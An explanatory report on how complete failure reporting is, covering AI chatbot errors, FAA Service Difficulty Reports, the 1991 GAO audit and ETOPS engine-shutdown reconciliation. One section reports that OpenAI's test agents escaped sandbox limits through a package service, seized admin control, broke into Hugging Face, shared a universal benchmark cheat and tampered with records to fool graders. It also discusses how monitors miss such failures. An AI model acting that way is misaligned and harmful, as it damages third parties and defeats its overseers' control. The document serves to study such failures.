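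A developer that relies on user complaints can also mistake a change in the kind of errors for an improvement in reliability. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 errors in a month, 100 obvious and 900 plausible, and users notice 95 of the obvious errors and 90 of the plausible ones. The developer then prevents 80 of the obvious errors. The next month, with the same amount of use, users notice 19 obvious errors and 90 plausible ones. Noticed errors have fallen by 41%, from 185 to 109, but actual errors have fallen by only 8%, from 1,000 to 920. Even if users report everything they notice, the completeness of the reports has fallen from 18.5% to about 12%.

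Developers tend to fix the errors people complain about, which are likely to be the obvious ones. Fixing them is reasonable, but the developer can't use the resulting fall in complaints to estimate how many plausible errors remain. To estimate that, the developer needs people to check a sample of answers, including ones nobody complained about, against a reliable source.

Users may also notice an error long after they receive the answer. A mistake in tax advice might come up in an audit two years later. By then, the company may have published its failure rate for that month and deleted the conversation. A rate calculated soon after a month ends will therefore usually be too low, and the company should update it as it learns of more errors.

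### How OpenAI noticed its agents' break-in

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and programs, often over many steps. The person who set the task may look only at the result, so a harmful step along the way can go unnoticed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents nine days after it began.

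OpenAI reconstructed the events in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026. Most of the July activity came from agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them away from the internet and the rest of its systems. The agents could obtain software packages through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted, but they began using it to leave notes for one another and later to reach the internet.

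| What the agents did | When | Who or what noticed | When OpenAI knew | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanged notes through Artifactory and reached the internet | Notes from 12 May, internet access by 26 May | An OpenAI team | Around 26 May | By 26 August |
| Took administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | Security alert on 27 June, then another on 5 July after an outage | 5 July | By 26 August |
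| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | Security alert | 19 July | By 26 August |

The fourth column is a simplification, because different people at OpenAI knew different things at different times. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging notes and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for services that respond on a network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

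The agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI did not find out until nine days later, after the agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working. Responders shut down the compromised service, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

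Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual account activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, and it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July.

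OpenAI found its link to Hugging Face by investigating the agents' activity on 19 July, which was not part of the break-in. Each company needed the other's evidence to make sense of its own. Without the 19 July activity, Hugging Face might still have traced the attack through the Artifactory address, but OpenAI would probably have learned of its own role later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that some of the earlier signals could have led to a faster response. Its staff had noticed the May and June events but had not recognised how serious they were. A count of only the incidents that the company treated as serious at the time would have left these events out.

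Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the events of May and June and for its response after 13 July.

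The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board during that week. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. OpenAI needed days to understand what was happening. A weekly or monthly review can still be useful for counting failures like this, but it will come too late to stop them.

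The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reported cases in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Until they do, nobody can fairly rank the companies by the number of incidents they disclose, since a company that discloses more may simply have looked harder.

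### What automated monitoring covers and misses

The three alerts at OpenAI in June and July came from network, account and service monitoring, which detected side effects of the agents' behavior, such as the port sweep and the outage. OpenAI has other safeguards that look more directly at what a model is doing, but it had not used them in these tests. It runs its cyber tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests because it wants to measure everything a model can do.

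OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, offers customers an "auto-review" mode as a safeguard. When an agent attempts an action that needs extra permission, a second model reviews it first and can block it or ask the user to confirm. OpenAI later ran this system on records from the incident and found in preliminary experiments that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

The result is encouraging because flagging a few actions early could have been enough to stop an agent. But OpenAI chose the records because it already knew they contained serious failures, so the result doesn't show how many subtler failures the system would miss in ordinary use, or how often it would flag harmless actions. The safeguard reviews only actions that need extra permission, and only for customers who use that mode.

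The share of failures that a monitor catches depends on its coverage, which is the share of use it examines, and its recall, which is the share of real failures in that use that it catches. If failures are equally common in monitored and unmonitored use, the share caught is coverage × recall. A monitor that examines 80% of conversations with a recall of 0.9 would then catch 72% of all failures.

Failures are often spread unevenly between monitored and unmonitored conversations. Suppose failures occur in 1 in 1,000 of 800,000 monitored conversations and 5 in 1,000 of 200,000 unmonitored ones. The monitored conversations then contain 800 failures and the unmonitored ones contain 1,000. The monitor catches 720 of the 1,800 failures, or 40%, even though its coverage (80%) and recall (90%) are the same as before.

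OpenAI's tests suggest that differences of this kind can be much larger. In ExploitGym tasks, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the software and standing instructions used in its products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they cover only one kind of misconduct on one set of tasks. If the result is roughly right, a low failure rate among customers is poor evidence of how often the same model fails in internal testing. A rate per customer conversation would also have left out the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer was using the agents.

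Failures can also cluster by task. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, and some may have been impossible. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them work. A reviewer who sampled mostly short, easy tasks would have found very little, and would have done better with long attempts at unsolved tasks.

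Monitors are worst at finding the plausible errors that users accept. A classifier can recognise a request for malware from the text, but it can't check a refund rule or a drug dose without a reliable source to compare it with. It also has no information about what happens after the conversation ends. Some business customers arrange for the AI company not to keep their conversations, so the company can't review them later.

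Companies can search the records they keep for missed failures, much as airlines search recorded flight data. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of model runs, including the models' written reasoning. It found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the models had also begun to probe off-limits systems more often. The evidence was already in the logs, but OpenAI learned what to look for only after the break-in. Such reviews are good at finding more cases of a known problem, but they may miss a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, just as flight-data software misses a deviation for which no one has set a limit.

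A model may also act in ways its monitors do not detect. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to tamper with records of their work to fool automated graders, although it says they did not alter the logs that its graders and monitors read. Even so, if the company has tested its monitor on failures the monitor's designers had not seen, an absence of alerts is much stronger evidence that the model did not fail.

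## Why airline failure reports were incomplete

When a mechanic finds a crack in a wing, the regulator and other airlines that fly the same airplane may find out only if the airline reports it. In the United States, airlines must by law send these reports, called Service Difficulty Reports (SDRs), to the FAA, but in 1991 government auditors found that some airlines filed far more than others.

### What airlines have to report

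Section 121.703 of the US aviation regulations requires airlines to report certain failures. The current text in the government's online edition, eCFR's *Records and Reports*, lists 17 kinds of failure, malfunction or defect. They include fires in flight, false fire warnings, fumes in the cabin, brake failures, cracks beyond accepted limits and faulty emergency exits. A separate clause covers any other failure that the airline believes has endangered or may endanger an aircraft.

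The list covers engine shutdowns only if they are caused by a flameout, ice or an object sucked into the engine, involve external damage, or affect more than one engine. If a crew shuts down one engine because its oil pressure is falling, the shutdown may meet none of these conditions, and the airline has to judge whether the failure was dangerous enough to report. Airlines in the ETOPS program must separately tell their FAA office about every unplanned shutdown, now within 96 hours, according to the copy of that rule on CustomsMobile. An analyst who counted only the shutdowns in SDRs could therefore get too low a rate even if every airline followed the SDR rule exactly.

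Until 1985 airlines had 24 hours to deliver each day's reports. Many complained that this was physically impossible, according to FAA's *Mechanical Reliability Reports* (1985), and the agency extended the limit to 72 hours and let them use the mail. FAA's *Operational and Structural Difficulty Reports* (1995), a proposal to change the rule, describes how the agency handled the reports it received. An FAA inspector reviewed each report and mailed it to Oklahoma City, where staff entered it into the national database. The FAA then sent weekly summaries to airlines, manufacturers, repair stations and its own offices.

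### The 1991 audit

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the program for a Senate subcommittee concerned about aging airliners. Such planes had drawn worldwide attention in April 1988, when the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 came apart in flight and one person died.

For GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991), auditors interviewed officials at the 12 largest US airlines by passenger revenue, the FAA's principal maintenance inspectors for those airlines, and 64 of the 75 FAA engineers responsible for certifying large aircraft (the other 11 were unavailable). They also reviewed parts of about 24,000 reports that scheduled airlines filed from 1987 to 1989. Scheduled and commuter airlines together filed 25,036 reports in 1989, so the auditors probably saw only some of the reports from those years.

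The part number was missing from 41% of the reports. Engineers need it to tell whether failures at different airlines involve the same part. A search for a particular valve by part number would have found only about 59% of the reports on it, if the number was missing as often for valves as for other parts. If airlines had reported only half of the valve's failures, the search would have found about 30% of them.

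Engineers also complained that reports of cracks did not give enough detail about their length, direction and exact location. Some reports lacked the aircraft's total flying hours or the time since a component's last overhaul, which engineers need to work out whether parts are failing early or wearing out. Some gaps are unavoidable, because the current rule forbids an airline to withhold a report for lack of details and requires it to send them later. This rule is good for counting failures, but only if someone follows up on the missing details.

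In interviews, officials at 11 of the 12 airlines said SDRs virtually never helped them identify a problem sooner than other sources did. Of the 64 engineers, 57 said SDRs had never alerted them to a problem that led to an airworthiness directive, an FAA order to correct a safety problem. These answers are weak evidence that reports were missing, because even a complete database would be of little use if its data arrived too late.

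Better evidence comes from comparing airlines that flew the same airplane. Ten of the 12 airlines flew the Boeing 727. In 1988, one of them averaged less than one report per 727 and another averaged more than six.

### The Boeing 767 slats

In 1990, two US airlines and two foreign ones found that the skin on the wing slats of eight Boeing 767s was separating from the structure underneath. Slats are movable panels along the front of the wing that help an airplane fly slowly for takeoff and landing. The airlines told Boeing about all eight cases. US airlines operated three of the airplanes, and the FAA received an SDR for only one of those three.

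That report had no effect on the response. By the time the FAA sent it to engineers who might have acted on it, Boeing had told the FAA about all eight airplanes, and engineers at Boeing and the FAA had worked out what was wrong. One senior FAA engineer in Seattle, who helped develop the airworthiness directive, didn't know that any airline had filed an SDR about the problem. The FAA issued the directive by telegraph on 21 September 1990, less than three months after the US airlines first reported the problem to Boeing.

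The SDR system had one of the three US cases and one of the eight known cases worldwide. The US reporting rule did not apply to foreign airlines. Because 47% of the US-built airliners then in operation were registered abroad, even perfect reporting by US airlines would have given the FAA only about half of the world's experience with them.

Three cases are too few to estimate how many SDRs were missing overall, and GAO chose this one to show the value of collecting reports worldwide. Boeing's count of eight may also be incomplete, because airlines had no legal duty to report malfunctions to the manufacturer. British Aerospace's regional aircraft division said that airlines filing SDRs rarely sent it the same information, according to the FAA's *Service Difficulty Reports* (2000). The division asked the FAA to make airlines send copies to manufacturers, but the FAA declined because anyone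 could read the reports in its database.

### Why airlines left failures out

Airline officials gave the auditors two reasons for the differences in reporting. The first was that the rule was vague, so airlines interpreted it differently. An industry committee suggested that the FAA fix this partly by giving examples of brake malfunctions that airlines did not need to report.

The second reason was publicity. The public could obtain SDRs under the Freedom of Information Act, and some airlines were reluctant to file reports that journalists or lawyers could use against them. An airline that reported everything might look less safe than a competitor that reported little.

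The auditors also criticised the slow, paper-based process. In May 1989, manufacturers told the FAA about an engine failure on the day it happened, but the agency took more than six weeks to send out similar information through the SDR program. Such delays make recent failure counts too low, even if every report eventually arrives. If failures are spread evenly over a year and the last six weeks of reports have not yet been processed, the count for that year is about 12% too low.

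The FAA was also not checking the data for trends, although its own policy required it. It had prepared only one trend analysis since 1985. An FAA official blamed staffing and budget cuts, and the section's staff had fallen from 17 in 1982 to seven. Engineers could copy the files to their own computers, but they told GAO that the poor quality of the data discouraged them. If anyone had routinely compared airlines, they would probably have questioned a fleet with less than one report per airplane.

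### Did some airlines have more failures?

An airline that filed six times as many reports per 727 as another may simply have had more failures. GAO acknowledged that a high count could mean either careful reporting or "excessively malfunctioning aircraft". The comparison did not adjust for flying hours, so an airline that flew each 727 twice as much could have had twice as many failures per airplane at the same hourly rate. Older airplanes or poor maintenance could also have widened the gap.

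The 1988 figures still limit how much this can explain. The table compares the airline with the most reports per 727 to the one with the fewest, assuming that the first reported every failure and filed no duplicates.

| Failures per airplane at the airline with most reports, relative to the one with fewest | Highest possible share of failures reported by the airline with fewest |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 17% |
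| 2 times as many | 33% |
| 4 times as many | 67% |
| 6 times as many | 100% |

If the first airline reported only some of its failures, the shares in the second column would be even lower, while duplicate records would raise them. The FAA acknowledged in 2000 that staff had been entering follow-up information about old failures as new failures, so an airline that sent many follow-ups could seem to have had more failures than it did.

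Underreporting seems likely to explain much of the difference. If the airline with the fewest reports had left nothing out, the real failure rates would have to differ by more than a factor of six. The officials who blamed vague rules had an interest in denying that their airplanes were unreliable, but in 2000 the FAA also conceded that subjective requirements had caused inconsistent reporting. The agency also knew of airplanes that had rolled, pitched or turned unexpectedly, some so badly that pilots needed full deflection of the controls to recover. Airlines could have reported these events under the clause about dangerous failures, but there was no sign in the database that they had.

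An audit of maintenance logs would have been a better test than interviews. Regulations require a log entry when someone acts on a failure critical to flight safety, so an auditor could have drawn the same number of entries from each airline and counted how many had become SDRs, a figure that interviews could not provide.

### Clearer rules and electronic reports

GAO recommended that the government consider handing the program to manufacturers or an independent organisation. GAO later reported that the FAA had kept the program, on the advice of a rulemaking committee, and changed its procedures. In 1995 the FAA proposed a more specific list of reportable events and proposed that reports include part numbers, serial numbers and flying hours. One change would have required reports of all engine flameouts and shutdowns, on the ground or in flight, except intentional ones such as those for training.

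The final version came out in September 2000. Some big airlines objected strongly. American said that SDRs took a lot of time and might have little or no value. Delta wanted to keep the words "in its opinion" because removing them would take away flexibility. The FAA replied that flexibility had been a problem with the database. Unions for pilots, flight attendants and mechanics supported the changes.

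The FAA assumed that the new rule would increase SDRs by 45%, but five commenters predicted a much bigger increase, possibly a doubling. The FAA had little data behind its figure, which it reached by allowing 3% for each of 15 changes. Even an accurate forecast would not have shown how many failures airlines had been hiding, because some of the extra reports would have covered events that airlines previously had no duty to report.

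The FAA postponed the new rule four times and withdrew it before it took effect, so nobody found out who was right. In its withdrawal notice, the agency accepted that it might have underestimated the cost, and said that filling the database with inappropriate data could make useful safety information harder to find (FAA, 2005). The earlier rule kept its list of events and still contains the clause about the airline's opinion.

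The FAA kept several of the smaller changes, which took effect in January 2006. Airlines now have 96 hours to file reports, which they send straight to Oklahoma City, and their inspectors review them in the database. The agency expected the longer deadline to reduce the number of follow-up reports. Even before 2006, repair stations no longer had to file their own reports on defects they found while working for an airline. In 1998, about 2,600 of their reports duplicated an airline's. These changes can reduce the number of reports without leaving out any failures, so the total is a poor measure of completeness.

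Four airlines joined a trial of electronic filing in 1990, but one dropped out and only one had sent any reports by the end of the year. The FAA later proposed making electronic filing compulsory for large airlines, but left it optional after objections. In 2005 one commenter said he had gone back to paper, which took him about one hour a week instead of the eight he had spent filing electronically. The FAA replied that improved instructions had solved earlier problems and that most users benefited, but gave no figures for the effect on the number of reports. Electronic filing makes reports faster to process and probably more consistent, but it does little to capture events that an airline decides are not reportable.

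### Protection for people who report

SDRs mainly concern broken equipment. Many failures also involve a person who made a mistake and may fear losing a job or license by admitting it. US regulators have set up separate programs for reporting such mistakes.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, accepts confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. The Aviation Safety Action Program, which dates from 1997, lets employees report to their own airline, which shares the information with the FAA. Airlines can disclose their own violations through a third program.

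These programs keep their reports in separate databases, so extra reports to them do not make the SDR database more complete. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2010) found that promising immunity from discipline encouraged people to take part, but not everyone did, and some still feared sanctions. The cost of equipment deterred some airlines, especially smaller ones, from sharing recorded flight data. The FAA did not know why particular airlines stayed out.

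The number of reports alone is not enough to measure how much immunity helped. Reports can also increase because more airlines join, or because a union starts reminding its members to file. Researchers could credit the increase to better reporting only if the number of failures stayed about the same or someone counted them independently.

Since November 2015, EU Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, mechanics, controllers and others, as well as airlines, to report listed safety events. Employers may not punish staff for mistakes they report, except in cases such as gross negligence. The regulation also keeps reports confidential, which addresses the fear of publicity that the 1991 auditors found among US airlines. The FAA, by contrast, has put SDRs on the internet.

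Protecting crews from punishment does not guarantee complete reporting, because they can't report events they did not notice. The EU regulation was already in force when crews at the European airline in the Cranfield study reported only about a tenth of the events in its flight data.

### Data that airlines keep

According to an Associated Press article in Newsday, a February 2026 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that FAA inspectors overseeing maintenance at United Airlines needed better training in getting and using the airline's safety data. The lack of training kept them from fully evaluating maintenance problems and trends. The auditors worked from May 2024 to December 2025, amid a series of maintenance-related incidents at United. The FAA agreed with most of their recommendations and planned to act on them by the end of 2026.

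JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up* notes that the report's title mentions "impediments" to getting airline data. The problem is not new, and the FAA had still not carried out every recommendation made since 2019 for improving its reviews of airlines' safety management systems and data, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks*.

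Inspectors can check whether an airline's reporting is complete by comparing its own records with the SDRs it filed. Without access to those records, they see mainly what the airline chose to report. Inspecting airplanes in person can also reveal unreported problems, but the Inspector General found that managers short of staff or travel money had told inspectors to do some inspections remotely, although FAA policy was to postpone them. Remote inspectors may miss or misidentify maintenance problems. These findings do not show that United withheld SDRs, and the published accounts of the audit give no estimate of how many were missing.

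## How regulators checked that engine shutdown reports were complete

An engine shutdown is easier to audit than most failures because several companies have reasons to record it. The airline has to handle the diversion and repair, the engine maker wants to know why its engine stopped, and the airplane maker has to keep the airplane approved. When the FAA set up ETOPS approval in 1985, it asked all of them about the same events. FAA specialists could then compare the companies' accounts, which they could not do with Service Difficulty Reports because those came mainly from airlines.

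### Matching reports from airlines and manufacturers

The FAA asked for enough detail to identify each shutdown, including the date, the airline, the symptoms, the engine's position and modification history, and the serial numbers of the airplane and engine. It planned to use data the companies already collected wherever it could. This saved them work, but any gaps in their records carried over into the approval.

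With these details an auditor can compare the lists event by event, not just by their totals, and follow up any event that is missing from one of them. This is called reconciliation, and accountants do much the same when they check a company's books against its bank statements.

Engine serial numbers are especially useful for matching an airline's shutdown records with a manufacturer's. The airline may record a shutdown in local time and the manufacturer in Greenwich time, so an event near midnight can have two dates. If both entries list the same serial number, they probably describe one event. If the same engine stops twice in a week, the auditor also needs the symptoms and the phase of flight to tell the shutdowns apart.

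The 1985 circular has no procedure for matching the lists. In an invented example of how an auditor could do it, a fleet logs 250,000 engine-hours in 12 months. The airlines' reports, the engine maker's list and the airplane maker's list each have five entries, so each gives a rate of 0.020 per 1,000 engine-hours, which just meets the US limit for 180-minute diversions.

| Date | Airline | Airlines' reports | Engine maker's list | Airplane maker's list | What the auditor concludes |
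| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shutdown |
| 3 April | B | Yes | Yes | No | Shutdown |
| 21 May | A | Yes | Yes, dated 22 May | Yes | One shutdown with two dates |
| 9 July | C | No | Yes | No | Shutdown that the engine maker learned of when the engine came in for repair |
| 30 August | B | Yes | No | Yes | Shutdown |
| 12 October | C | No | No | Yes | Diversion with an engine at idle, so not a shutdown |
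| 2 December | A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shutdown |

The fleet had at least six shutdowns, a rate of 0.024, which is above the limit. The three totals agreed only because the errors happened to cancel out, so an auditor who compared the totals would have found nothing wrong. An auditor who merged the lists by date alone would have counted the May shutdown twice.

Airline C reported neither of its events. The October diversion may not have been reportable, but the unreported July shutdown is a good reason to go through the rest of that airline's records.

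The auditor should also compare the airplane maker's hours with the engine maker's. Airplane makers usually count flight-hours, and 125,000 flight-hours on twin-engine airplanes should correspond to about 250,000 engine-hours. If the engine maker has recorded only 240,000, it may be missing an airline's hours, and perhaps that airline's shutdowns.

### Diversions, engine changes and other traces

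A shutdown missing from all three lists could still show up in the figures on engine removals, delays, cancellations and diversions that the FAA collected to judge reliability. The staff who record a late departure or order a replacement engine may have nothing to do with shutdown reports, so these records can exist even when the report does not.

Several rules make a shutdown likely to leave traces in an airline's records. After a shutdown, a pilot has to land at the nearest suitable airport, so a mid-ocean shutdown should appear in the records as a diversion. The 1985 circular also called for procedures to keep the airplane off ETOPS routes until the airline had taken suitable corrective action. In some cases the airline had to make another flight to confirm that the repair had worked.

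An auditor can therefore start with a diversion or an engine change and work back to an unreported shutdown. Suppose Airline D in the invented fleet diverted a flight on 18 November and replaced one of the plane's engines two days later, but listed no shutdown. The auditor asks for the recorded flight data and finds that the engine received no fuel for the last hour of the flight. This is the fleet's seventh shutdown, and it raises the rate to 0.028.

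Brief shutdowns leave fewer records. A pilot who shuts an engine down to clear a compressor stall can restart it and continue to the destination, and the mechanics may leave the engine on the wing. A crew that shuts an engine down ten minutes before landing may not divert either. The shutdowns this kind of audit misses are therefore probably milder than average. They still count in the rate, and a fault that caused a brief stall on one flight could stop an engine permanently on another.

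### Airlines with unusually low shutdown rates

The FAA also planned to compare each airline's shutdown record with those of other airlines and with the world-fleet average. If an airline's rate is high, the FAA can look for problems in its maintenance or training. A very low rate is harder to interpret, because the airline may look after its engines well or may not report all its shutdowns.

A low rate can have other causes. An airline that flies long routes has fewer takeoffs and climbs per engine-hour, and engines stop less often in cruise. An airline's engines may also be too new to have shown their problems. EASA considers that an individual engine needs 3,000 to 4,000 hours in service to do so, about a year at ten hours a day. The FAA normally wanted an airline to have 12 months' experience with the airplane and engine, and it could ask for more if the airline had made unusually few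 takeoffs or had not yet done any heavy maintenance.

Chance matters most for small airlines. If the world fleet has 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, an airline that logs 50,000 engine-hours a year should expect one shutdown but has a 37% chance of having none. The chance of a year with no shutdowns drops to 5% at about 150,000 engine-hours, or about 20 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day. At a world-fleet rate of 0.01, an airline would need about 300,000 engine-hours to reach 5%, so comparing an airline with the world fleet becomes less useful as engines improve.

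For large airlines, other records can help to distinguish good maintenance from missing reports. Suppose two airlines each log 200,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. The average for that many hours is four shutdowns, five engine-related diversions and 20 unscheduled removals. The first airline had one diversion and 24 removals, as expected if its mechanics catch faults early. The second had five diversions and 20 removals. Its engines apparently had about as many problems as average, so the auditor should examine the five diverted flights. They may include unreported shutdowns, or cases where the crew left a failing engine at idle instead of shutting it down.

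The FAA gave airlines a reason to want a low engine shutdown rate. Under the 1985 circular, an airline could apply to fly up to 138 minutes from an airport, 15% beyond the 120-minute limit. One condition was special maintenance that kept its shutdown rate significantly below the world-fleet average. An unreported shutdown would have helped the airline's case, although it also had to meet conditions on its crew training, its dispatch procedures and the number of minor defects it left unrepaired. According to its 2007 rule, the FAA dropped this provision in 1988 and brought back 138-minute approvals in 1994.

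### Reviewing shutdowns one by one

The Propulsion System Reliability Assessment Board, a group of FAA specialists, reviewed each significant failure and looked for a correction. It had to judge whether the correction was sufficient and check that it was in place. It also followed the shutdown rate over six-month and 12-month periods, with quarterly updates.

A missing report can do less harm to this kind of review than to a shutdown rate. Suppose a fleet has ten shutdowns, nine from a cracked oil tube and one from a faulty sensor. Leaving out any one of them lowers the rate by 10%. The specialists will still require a stronger tube if one of the oil tube failures is missing, but if the sensor failure is missing, the sensor will go uncorrected in every engine.

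The review could also reveal missing events. If a modification history showed that the engine maker had redesigned a bearing, an engineer could ask which failures led to the change and check whether they were on the list. When the data came from a foreign manufacturer or airline, the FAA would invite that country's regulator to take part. That regulator might have its own reports from the airline and could notice if one was missing from the list.

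The FAA said it would publish a report on each assessment. The report had to cover whether the engines were reliable enough and which modifications, operating conditions and maintenance they needed. It did not have to include how complete the data were. When the specialists calculated the chance of losing both engines, they could adjust the second engine's shutdown rate to allow for scattered data, a worsening trend or too little information. They could presumably have used this adjustment to allow for missing reports too, although the circular does not mention them.

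### Monthly reports in the United States

The circular dealt mainly with what the FAA needed before an approval. The FAA has since replaced it, most recently in 2008, and the 2007 rule made much of the reporting an ongoing legal requirement. The airplane maker and the engine maker must each report every month, so the agency gets two lists of the same shutdowns.

Under section 21.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024 copy), the reports must also list the ETOPS airlines with their permitted diversion times, flight-hours and numbers of flights. An auditor can use this list to find airlines that fly a lot without reporting a shutdown. But it has to cover only the ETOPS fleet, while the shutdown rate covers the world fleet, so the list may leave out airlines that fly the same airplane only on short routes.

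Section 21.4 does not specify who should compare the two manufacturers' lists. If the manufacturers report to different certification offices, someone at the FAA has to bring the reports together to find shutdowns that appear on only one list.

Unreported shutdowns also make it easier for manufacturers to qualify for quarterly reporting, which requires a shutdown rate within the limit. The effect is limited because quarterly reports must still include every shutdown, but the FAA will learn of problems later.

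The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix P to Part 121* (August 2026 copy) requires an airline to be able to show before approval that it can achieve and maintain any required level of engine reliability. After approval, the airline must monitor that reliability and take action at specified shutdown rates. An auditor can compare the notices that the airline must send the FAA under section 121.374 with the manufacturers' entries for that airline. The number of reports she can compare depends on who was flying the airplane.

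| Airline | What the airline must report to the FAA | How the shutdown reaches the manufacturers' reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US airline in the ETOPS program | Every unplanned shutdown | Through the airline, or when an engine comes in for repair |
| US airline outside the program | Only shutdowns that meet the conditions for a Service Difficulty Report | The same |
| Foreign airline | Normally nothing, because it reports to its own regulator | The same |

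The FAA's data are therefore best for US airlines in the ETOPS program. For foreign airlines, which may fly a large part of the world fleet, the data depend largely on what the airlines tell the manufacturers.

Reporting rules are stricter for airplanes that the FAA approved without a full service record, through Early ETOPS. The manufacturer must identify its data sources and their content in advance. It must report precautionary thrust reductions, a reduced ability to restart an engine in flight, and any unscheduled removal for a condition that could have led to a reportable event. For twins, these duties last for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours and until the shutdown rate is stable and within its limit. These requirements give the FAA a much better chance of finding an unlisted shutdown, because for it to go unnoticed, the airline would also have to leave out the diversion and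 the engine change.

Manufacturers have mixed incentives. They need to know about failures to fix them, and they must issue service information to airlines to keep the world-fleet shutdown rate within its limit. But if the rate exceeds the limit, the FAA asks what they are doing about it and can order modifications or withdraw the ETOPS approval. An engine maker therefore has some reason to hope that a doubtful event was not a shutdown.

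### European monitoring of mature engines

EASA guidance expects an airline to notify both its regulator and the manufacturer within 72 hours of a shutdown, though the airline may use another method if the regulator accepts it. The FAA declined to require this direct reporting to manufacturers for Service Difficulty Reports. In its section on Early ETOPS, EASA notes that manufacturers depend on airlines for data about incidents.

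Airlines also give their regulator an assessment at least once a month, with the engine-hours flown and the 12-month average rates of engine shutdowns for all causes and of engine removals. With both rates, the regulator can easily see if an airline removes engines as often as others but hardly ever shuts one down. If the airline's ETOPS airplanes are part of a larger fleet of the same type, the assessment may cover the whole fleet. That gives a steadier rate but would make a gap in reports from the ETOPS airplanes harder to see.

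Complete reports matter even more in Europe because EASA can accept a shorter service record. It normally asks for 100,000 engine-hours and 12 months in service for a new type of engine, or 50,000 engine-hours for one derived from an engine already approved for ETOPS. If an engine has three shutdowns in 100,000 engine-hours, one missing report lowers its apparent rate from 0.030 to 0.020 per 1,000 engine-hours. If it has two in 50,000, one missing report lowers the apparent rate from 0.040 to 0.020.

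After approval, the manufacturer sends EASA a reliability assessment every quarter. A Reliability Tracking Board, usually made up of airplane and engine specialists, meets often at first and less often as experience grows. EASA ends the meetings when it declares a family of products mature. To be declared mature, an airplane family needs at least 250,000 flight-hours and an engine family at least 500,000 operating hours. The family must also have flown in a wide range of conditions, and every approved model must have met its reliability target for at least two years.

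From then on, the manufacturer monitors reliability itself. It must tell EASA if an event or trend suggests that the rate is going above the limit. Otherwise it sends basic statistics once a year.

This is a sensible way to use a small staff, since new designs usually have more unknown faults than old ones. But a product can qualify as mature even if its reports are incomplete. If some airlines gradually stop reporting, the reported rate will fall and the product will look more stable, and EASA may then receive less information that could reveal the problem. EASA also cannot match individual events using yearly statistics. The manufacturer could if it kept a full list of events, but it would have to ask airlines for their lists.

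### Shutdowns that are on no list

Reconciling the lists finds only shutdowns that appear on at least one of them. If an airline tells nobody about a shutdown, the lists can all agree and still be incomplete. Both manufacturers may also have learned of a shutdown from the same airline message, in which case their records don't independently confirm it. An engine repair shop's records are better evidence because the shop sees the engine regardless of what the airline reported.

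The long-term fall in the reported shutdown rate was probably mostly a real improvement. According to the FAA's 2007 rule, ETOPS flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. For missing reports to explain the whole fall, airlines would have had to leave out more than half of their shutdowns by 2004, even if they had reported every one in the 1980s. That is very unlikely, because they would also have had to hide diversions, engine changes and investigations. Part of the fall could be explained by crews becoming more willing to leave failing engines at idle instead of shutting them down.

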